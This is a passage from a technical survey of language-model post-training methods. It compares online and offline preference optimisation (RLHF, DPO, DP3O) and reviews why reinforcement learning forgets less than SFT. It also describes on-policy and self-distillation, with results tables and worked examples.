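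Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to express complicated ones. The argument needs this assumption because, if reward models and policies can express the same functions, there are equally many of each to choose from, and their number gives neither an advantage. Under this assumption, fitting the reward model yields a simple reward and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it, so the two stages consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies.

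They proved that RLHF gives the same result as direct fitting restricted to this smaller set of policies, as long as the policy network can represent every policy in the set. This shows how a reward model could help without adding information. Experiments are needed to tell whether real reward models are simple enough for this effect to matter.

### The experiments with summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They trained the offline DPO policy and the reward model from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs. For what they call online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from a policy, then used the one the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. The loss and training settings were the same as for offline DPO.

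The policy generated all these summaries in a single batch before training, so strictly speaking this is offline training on the starting policy's own responses. The experiments therefore can't show the effect of continually generating new samples during training. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o, from Swamy and colleagues' submission to ICLR 2026.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
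|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| "Online" DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| "Online" DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the SFT model, the variant with a reward model won by about 6 points. In another version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues report a steady gap of 10 to 12 points as they use smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. This is hard to reconcile with the 6 points in the table, and the conference submission leaves the experiment out.

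The steady gap also fits somewhat poorly with their explanation, which implies that the gap should vanish once there is enough data to determine the policy directly. They reply that the dataset is probably far too small for this. That may be true, but then neither a steady gap nor a shrinking one would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

One experiment tested whether judging summaries is simple by having reward models of different sizes choose the best of up to 25 summaries from the same policy. Models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters chose about equally well, while larger policies wrote better summaries. The reward models could have performed alike because judging summaries is simple, or because noisy human labels limit what even a large reward model can learn.

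Their best tests are two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. One was to summarise a post in two words, which leaves hardly any continuations to plan for. The other used ROUGE-L as the reward, a score that measures how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could simply write it down. In both tasks, the training started from the offline DPO policy:

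| Task (1.4 billion parameters) | Offline DPO | After "online" DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Summaries with ROUGE-L as the reward, score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage nearly disappeared in the two-word task and disappeared completely with ROUGE-L, as Swamy and colleagues had predicted. A second pass of offline DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score to 0.358, so the score had room to improve.

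But other explanations predict much the same results. When answers are only two words long, the policy has little room to drift from its training data, and 25 low-temperature samples probably contain many duplicates. ROUGE-L scores depend on reference summaries that the reward model isn't given, so its labels are probably poor. Online training shouldn't help much when the reward model is poor, whichever explanation is right.

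### How strongly the other explanations were tested

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations of the gap, but did not test them equally hard:

| Possible reason for online training's advantage | Evidence offered | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The information argument | No experiment |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference | Same DPO loss in both versions; results from other studies | Weak to moderate |
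| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts added at most 0.5 points | Moderate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A gain remained when the SFT model wrote all the pairs | Moderate |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Separate reward models chose the best summaries | Supported, but not explained |

The argument about the reference policy is flawed because using the same loss on different responses does not keep the regularisation the same. DPO's penalty covers only the responses it trains on. HyPO provides better evidence that regularisation does not fully explain the gap, since it applies a KL penalty on fresh samples and still did worse than PPO.

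The test with less varied data supports Tang and colleagues more than Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. Here the SFT model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8% and "online" DPO from the SFT model reached 58.8%, a gap of only 2 points, compared with 6 when other policies had written the offline pairs. If using a separate reward model were the main advantage, it should have helped here too. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4o was also the final judge, which favoured offline DPO, while "online" DPO benefited from choosing from 25 summaries instead of two.

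A further round starting from the offline DPO policy raised the win rate to 65.2%. This gain shows that training with the reward model could still help, but it also required new samples from the improved policy.

Swamy and colleagues measured how well each type of model predicted human choices in held-out pairs, using a likelihood score for which guessing gives 0.5. At 1.4 billion parameters, the separate reward model scored 0.593, a policy fitted directly without a reference scored 0.567, and DPO scored 0.526. More than half of DPO's deficit therefore appeared when the reference policy was added, rather than when a policy replaced the separate reward model. The separate model was also trained with a learning rate ten times as high as the other two, so even the remaining difference may not be due to judging being simpler than writing.

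### Giving offline training a reward model

If a separate judge is what matters, offline training should improve when it gets one, even without new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method they call DP3O. They first fit a preference model to the fixed pairs. For each pair, it estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred response really is better. The policy then trains on the same pairs with this loss:

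$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big],\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of the same preference according to the policy's implicit reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. With $\alpha=1$, the method is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0$ and $\hat p=0.7$, training moves the implicit reward gap toward 0.85 and shrinks it if it grows larger, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

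The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, with a larger reward model as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues compared DP3O with iterative DPO, in which the policy generated eight new responses per prompt over three rounds. They also ran iterative DPO with labels from the policy's implicit reward instead of the separate model. The four results allow the effects of fresh samples and a separate reward model to be examined separately. Each figure averages the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

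| Responses | No separate preference model | Separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New responses in each round | 66.8% | 72.7% |

The separate reward model added 4.7 points with fixed pairs and 5.9 with new responses. New responses added 3.5 points without the separate model and 4.7 with it. Each factor therefore helped even without the other, and by similar amounts. The comparison is slightly uneven because DP3O used the reward model's probabilities, while iterative DPO used only its choice of winner and loser. When iterative DPO also used the probabilities, its win rate rose to 74.3%.

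Zhang and colleagues call the separate model a key factor in the gap, and these numbers support that. They also write that DP3O matches iterative DPO, but in these results it closed only half of the gap, though it took 1.55 hours of training instead of 2.67. On larger models it improved modestly on DPO, raising the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

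Another experiment tested whether separate preference models and policies behave like the same set of functions, as the equivalence theorem assumes. Each training pair had a randomly chosen winner, so there was nothing to learn except the individual labels. DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate model did no better than guessing, even though both started from the same SFT model and used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes. The theorem's main assumption therefore seems to fail in practice, and DPO is more prone to fitting noise.

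A separate preference model is only useful if it is accurate. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the preferences, DP3O reached 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and ordinary DPO 49.1%. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, far below DP3O's 39.9% and ordinary DPO's 37.6%. Generating new responses gives an inaccurate preference model more opportunities to introduce errors into the policy's training.

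### What each account explains

Tang and colleagues' emphasis on sampling explains why shuffled data and data from a strong policy worked badly, and why the gap in Swamy and colleagues' experiment shrank when the learner had written the offline pairs. It also explains why new responses helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment even when the policy labelled them itself. It doesn't explain DP3O's gain without new responses, or why order mattered so little on Chatbot Arena.

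The idea that judging is easier to learn explains DP3O's gain and the accuracy of separate reward models on new responses. It also predicted the two tasks on which the advantage disappeared. But it doesn't easily explain the result of the shuffling test, in which the offline policy had all the proxy's labels and still did worse. It also doesn't explain why responses from the starting model made better training data than those from a much stronger policy.

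The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts better than either alone. A reward model can extract a more reliable judgment from the old pairs than DPO does, and scoring fresh samples applies that judgment to the responses the policy is currently likely to give. Both steps make better use of the information about human preferences already in the pairs without adding to it, so they don't violate the data processing inequality.

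Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger gap on tasks that require longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations or work by software agents. A fair test would require fitting the reward model to the offline data alone, because checking an agent's answers against known solutions adds information that the offline pairs may lack.

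## Why training on the model's own outputs forgets less

A model that learns something new can get worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. They usually measure it as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the new training data. If $a_j$ is the accuracy on earlier task $j$ before training and $a_j'$ is the accuracy afterwards, then over $M$ tasks

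$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_j - a_j'\big)$$

A model that barely changes will forget little, so Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. The language models learned either from demonstrations or through GRPO with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no KL penalty.

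For each method, dozens of models were trained with different settings to find the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on the earlier tasks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on maths. The models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs also changed much more under SFT, so the lower scores are probably not due only to a change in answer format.

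In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and tested it on the other two, along with maths and two safety datasets. For SFT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the demonstrations. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama's gain on the new task and its average drop on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

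| New task | SFT: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

Both groups attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, but they explain it differently. Chen and colleagues argue that it lets a model shift probability towards the new task without taking it from old behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues make two claims that need separate evidence: sampling from the current model keeps it close to where it started, and a model that stays close forgets little.

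### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that, of the quantities they tested, the best predictor of forgetting across training methods was the forward KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over prompts from the new task.

They examined the link between KL divergence and forgetting most closely in a toy task. A small network that could already recognise items of clothing learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the right parity, so "0" and "8" were as correct as "4" for a picture of a 4. A single curve related KL divergence to forgetting for both SFT and reinforcement learning, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights moved had an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence had an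 $R^2$ of 0.71.

The toy task also let Shenfeld and colleagues separate the effect of distance from that of the training method. Suppose the untrained network, shown a 4, outputs "4" half the time, "8" 20% of the time, "0" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the proportions among the even digits, which gives 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. When the SFT labels were drawn from this distribution, the network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning, but it forgot much more when every even digit was labelled "0". SFT can therefore preserve old abilities very well if its demonstrations stay close enough to the model's own outputs.

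Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 ($R^2$ = 0.27 for a linear fit). GRPO on arithmetic puzzles moved the smallest Llama by a KL divergence of 70.6 without any forgetting, while SFT on general knowledge moved the smallest Qwen by only 9.2 and lowered its score by 11.9 points, so distances on different tasks aren't comparable. Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest distance and the smallest drop, but of the two versions of SFT, the one with the larger distance often had the smaller drop.

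### Fresh samples or negative examples

Like Tajwar and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of sampling from the current model from that of lowering the probability of bad responses. They trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Raises correct answers only | Also lowers wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
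| Answers from other sources | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, was trained with wrong answers from another model. Forgetting depended on the source of the answers, while negative examples had little effect. The agreement in the first row is unsurprising, because subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the expected update unchanged. The second row is more informative, though it covers only one task and one loss. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results support the same conclusion, although REINFORCE learned so little about arithmetic puzzles that its lack of forgetting there is weak evidence. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made no difference in most of their tests.

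These experiments tested a rival explanation from Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues understood Lai, Zhao and colleagues to attribute the smaller drop to negative examples, while Chen and colleagues understood them to attribute it to the way GRPO computes advantages.

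In a revision from June 2026, Lai and colleagues instead attribute the reduced forgetting to selective updates. When all the sampled answers to a question get the same score, GRPO makes no update from that question, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer even if the question is far too hard for the model. They say they have not formally proved this explanation. The four-way test doesn't refute it, since REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 also makes no update from a question when every attempt fails.

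Other results do count against it. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, which also leaves out every question the model can't solve, and forgetting was still severe. When Lai and colleagues removed such questions before running GRPO, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although those questions should have contributed almost nothing to training. In their main comparison, SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, and on one medical task it reached 62.2% while GRPO reached only 41.3%. GRPO may therefore have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

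### Why fresh samples might limit the drift

Suppose a model answers a prompt wrongly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of three correct answers, with probabilities of 40%, 15% and 5%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives 67%, 25% and 8%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the original model, which is 0.51 in this example. Training the model to match a teacher that always gives the third answer would make it equally accurate but raise the divergence to 3.0.

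They then show that a policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward amounts to repeatedly discarding the current model's wrong answers, then moving the model towards what remains. Under certain conditions, this leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. One condition is that the model fits each target exactly, or with errors that shrink fast enough. Another is that the set of possible policies has a certain mathematical property, which they acknowledge neural networks generally lack.

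Ordinary gradient steps don't meet the first condition even in this small example. The average reward is 0.6, so the first update raises the logits of the three correct answers by 0.16, 0.06 and 0.02. The most common one keeps gaining relative to the other two and eventually takes nearly all the probability. The model ends at a distance of 0.92, which is above the minimum but far below 3.0. So the theorem is too strong as a description of real training, but its main idea still holds.

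The proof also concerns reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting better. This mismatch hardly matters in the toy task, where reverse KL also predicted forgetting well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

The result seems to contradict the common intuition that reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT, because reverse KL allows a model to drop old behaviour more readily than the forward KL that SFT minimises. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves in place of a language model. The intuition was right when the model was a single bell curve that had to move from the old task to the new one. The model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

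They then gave the model two bell curves, one on the old task and one about halfway to the new task. This is the better analogy for a language model, which has many separate behaviours. Forward KL stretched the second curve and took probability from the first to cover the new task, which reduced the overlap with the old task by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. When the new task was further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

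### How fresh the samples need to be

The starting model's own correct answers are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model. SFT on them should therefore cause very little forgetting, as in the toy task. Yet when Chen and colleagues did this with the smallest Llama on general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, so it ended up far from the starting model even though its training data came from a nearby distribution.

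A likely reason is that the dataset contained at most five answers per prompt, and training went over them twice. SFT keeps updating the model until it reproduces those particular wordings. With fresh samples, the updates towards different correct answers cancel out on average once every answer is correct. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then gained less on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

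In tests on two Qwen models, SFT with answers regenerated at the start of each pass matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. As with semi-online DPO, moderately fresh data provided most of the benefit.

### Drift on the old tasks

The bell-curve simulation treats old and new behaviour as possible answers to the same prompt. In practice they usually belong to different prompts. A model that practises arithmetic puzzles never samples replies to medical questions, so nothing in the training directly protects those replies. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL divergence should therefore be measured on the old task. They prove that

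$$\text{change in old-task reward} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on old-task prompts. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 200 tokens, an average of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.1. An average of 0.01 guarantees nothing. Divergence on the new task can stand in for this quantity only if the two tasks are similar enough.

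Luo and colleagues also suspect that earlier studies used tasks that pretraining had largely covered. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five recent datasets, one after another. With SFT, the model averaged 62.8% on the tasks when tested right after training on each, but 40.3% after all five. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the average fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, which is less forgetting than with SFT but still a lot.

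Average scores can make forgetting look smaller than it is. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on a single subject with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a test of counting objects fell by as much as 67% relative to the starting model, while the average over ten tests stayed about the same because other scores improved. With a KL penalty on the training prompts, the score on one test still fell by 36%. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on random strings of tokens kept the worst drop below 10%, which supports the view that forgetting depends on how far the model drifts outside the new task. Text-only models forgot far less, so the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues may hold better for text than for images.

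Robot models also show that on-policy training may need other conditions to limit forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robots learned a series of tasks through reinforcement learning with little forgetting. Switching to SFT caused severe forgetting, but removing any of the method's other necessary ingredients had a similar effect.

### An experiment in which the source made little difference

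In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed the source of the responses and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token, in text generated by either the student or the teacher. They varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence separately.

At the lower learning rate, average accuracy on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the training text mattered much less. In a finer comparison of learning rates, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the model's own outputs. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task.

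This is strong evidence against the idea that on-policy text itself protects against forgetting, but weaker evidence against the argument about distance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can settle on whichever correct answers are closest to its own. Here the teacher's probabilities set the same target in both versions, so the student's own samples had less room to lead to a closer solution. The students also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the responses were short.

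### Keeping earlier safety training

Fine-tuning can make a model forget to refuse harmful requests. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths lowered both safety and helpfulness scores, and the scores fell further as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues found no such advantage when they ran SFT on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

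A developer who wants to add a skill to a model that already has safety training therefore has reason to train it on its own, regularly regenerated answers, use a low learning rate, or do both. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their tests, so the evidence for this doesn't come only from maths scores, but they counted those datasets only as part of an average. Because an average could hide a drop in refusals, refusals need a separate test after every round of training.

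On-policy data does not preserve refusals when the training signal itself works against them. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused far less often after DPO on pairs of its own responses, even though the labels favoured refusing. Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. Kumar and colleagues point out that preventing forgetting does not show that the original behaviour was safe.

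## Teachers that grade the model's own outputs

On-policy distillation trains a model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, but with a target for every token, as in SFT. The model, often called the student, writes the response, and a teacher, usually a larger or more specialised model, supplies the targets, as the expert does in the imitation-learning algorithm DAgger.

### How it works, token by token

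Each round of training has three steps:

1. The learner writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the response. At each position, it computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the learner wrote up to that point. It doesn't write anything.
3. An update moves the learner's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's, and the updated learner writes the next batch.

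The usual loss adds up the reverse KL divergence over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teach}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The gradient treats the sampled text as fixed, so it ignores how a different token would have changed everything after it.

Suppose the learner has just written "3 × 14 = 32", which is wrong, and only three tokens can come next.

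| | "So" | "Wait" | "Then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Teacher's probability | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Log of learner's over teacher's | 2.48 | −1.10 | 0.69 |
| Change in the learner's logit | −0.75 | +0.70 | +0.05 |

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratios in the third row, weighted by the learner's probabilities, which is 1.23. Each token's logit changes by the learner's probability for that token times the difference between 1.23 and its log-ratio (1.23 minus the log-ratio). After a step of size 1, the learner gives "Wait" a probability of 61% and "So" 29%. The logit of "Then" rises slightly, even though the learner already gives it more probability than the teacher does, because the learner's probability for "So" exceeds the teacher's by a much larger factor.

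SFT on correct solutions would probably never train this choice, since no demonstration contains "3 × 14 = 32". Reinforcement learning would train it, but a score of 0 for the whole response wouldn't identify this as the place to stop and check. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) calls the signal dense in distillation and SFT and sparse in reinforcement learning.

A version that takes less compute uses only the token that the learner sampled. The advantage in the policy gradient is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the learner's, which is −2.48 if the learner sampled "So" and +1.10 if it sampled "Wait". The update is the same on average but noisier.

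### From small models to merging specialists

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in this general form in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. They trained T5 models of three sizes, from 77 to 800 million parameters, to match a T5 model with about 3 billion. Compared with standard distillation on fixed text, the learners' average improvement across the three sizes was 2.1 times as large in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. The learners went through SFT first, because the teacher's feedback is useful only if their responses are good enough. Agarwal and colleagues tried both directions of the KL divergence and found that the best choice depended on the task.

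By 2026 the method was common in large training runs. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the Chinese model families trained with it. One attraction is the saving in computation. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab matched reinforcement learning on maths with about a tenth of the computation. That saving depends on having a good teacher that has already been trained.

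Several developers now use distillation to merge specialist models into one. They train separate models for areas such as maths, coding and conversation, then have a single learner answer prompts from every area while the matching specialist scores each response. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *MOPD* (2026) lists the alternatives: reinforcement learning on all areas at once, reinforcement learning on one area after another, and averaging the specialists' weights.

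The developers differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Motif 3's training used only the teacher's probability for the sampled token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, because this gives more stable gradients. Storing all these probabilities could take 100,000 numbers per position instead of one. DeepSeek avoids this by saving the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputing the probabilities from it, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains.

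These reports show that the method works at scale, but not that it beats SFT on the specialists' responses. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares the two on a Qwen3 learner with 1.7 billion parameters. With teachers of the same size, both methods recovered at least 96% of the teachers' performance on agent tasks. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, SFT recovered 99.3% and on-policy distillation only 73.3%. But the learner's performance on other tasks fell by 14.8 points with SFT, compared with 3.3 with distillation.

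### A model that teaches itself from demonstrations

Many developers have demonstrations but no stronger teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to get on-policy training from demonstrations alone. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The same model plays both roles. As the learner, it sees only the prompt $x$ and writes a response. As the teacher, it sees the prompt and a demonstration $c$, along with an instruction to give an answer of its own, and its probabilities become the targets:

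$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the learner's, so the teacher changes during training too. The formula uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with forward KL.

The argument for using this teacher instead of imitating the demonstration directly is that the teacher stays closer to the original model. On a tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations. The original model chose the correct tool call 42% of the time, and 100% of the time with the demonstration in its prompt, which is unsurprising because the demonstration shows the right call.

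In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or medical reasoning. They compared self-distillation with three baselines: ordinary SFT, a reweighted SFT that approximates on-policy training, and SFT followed by distillation from the original model to restore lost abilities. They measured old abilities on six standard benchmarks. Only self-distillation improved the new skill without a significant loss of old abilities. When one model learned all three skills in turn through self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones, but with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next.

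They also taught the model facts about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining. Some test questions were directly about these facts, and others relied on them indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
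| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

A further test on tool use separated the effect of the teacher from that of on-policy sampling. Training on responses the same teacher wrote in advance worked better than SFT on the demonstrations but worse than training on the learner's own responses, so on-policy sampling added to the benefit of a good teacher.

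The method needs a model that learns well from context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. It also struggled to make larger changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning. The learner sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text" although its prompt contained no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly prevented this. Training took about four times as long as SFT.

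### When the teacher has the solution

A thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation worsened all five thinking models they trained on maths solutions, even though such models seem ideal candidates for the method. They also ran two controls in which a larger model, Qwen3-8B, taught Qwen3-1.7B with and without the solution in its prompt. The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions.

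| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% |

The last row is a relative drop of 17%. The larger teacher helped only when it wasn't given the solution, so on-policy distillation itself can't be the problem. The length limit in training can't be the whole problem either. Training responses stopped at 4,096 tokens and test responses could run to 38,912, but the run that helped had the same limits.

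Kaur and colleagues suggest that giving the teacher the solution suppresses useful doubt. In the responses they examined, a teacher without the solution tended to support words like "wait" and "maybe", while a teacher with it gave them much lower probabilities, even in a response that went on to reach the right answer. This is the opposite of what the example above might suggest. Hesitation is of little use when the answer is already in the prompt, but the learner copies the teacher's confidence without having the answer. After training with the larger teacher and the solution, the learner wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. Training with the same teacher without the solution left the rate almost unchanged.

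The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long responses. With a limit of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as before or better. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it the full solution. This might explain why Shenfeld and colleagues, using demonstrations that contained answers but no reasoning, raised the accuracy of a thinking model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the loss of hesitation causes the loss of accuracy.

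Does the teacher even need the solution to the right problem? Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced it with other text and kept the rest of the training the same. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, with thinking turned off, on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition:

| Text added to the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
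|---|---|
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| The solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| None | 1.2% |

The untrained model scored 23.2%. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from how a worked maths solution changes the teacher's general behaviour, rather than from the answer the solution reveals. Their evidence is good, but they trained only one model per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

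The last row is strange because a teacher with the same weights and exactly the same input as the learner would give identical probabilities. The learner would have nothing to learn, and accuracy should have stayed near 23%. Something else in the setup, perhaps the wording of the teacher's prompt, must have seriously hurt accuracy. A worked solution might then help partly by counteracting that harm.

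With thinking off, solutions to other problems raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 55.8%. But in Kaur and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 75.8% on the same competition with thinking on, before any extra training. Self-distillation may therefore mostly restore reasoning that the model could already do, which would also explain why it hurts models that are already using that reasoning.

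### When the learner can't use the signal

A good teacher without any special information can fail too. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao et al., 2026) traces many failures to tokens that the learner almost never produces. Suppose the learner in the first example gives "So" 90%, "Then" 9.9% and "Wait" only 0.1%, while the teacher's probabilities stay the same. The logits change by −0.205 for "So", +0.196 for "Then" and +0.009 for "Wait". The update lowers the logit of the learner's most likely token, but nearly all of the increase goes to "Then", which also has a low probability under the teacher. With forward KL, each logit changes by the teacher's probability minus the learner's, so the change for "Wait" would be +0.90.

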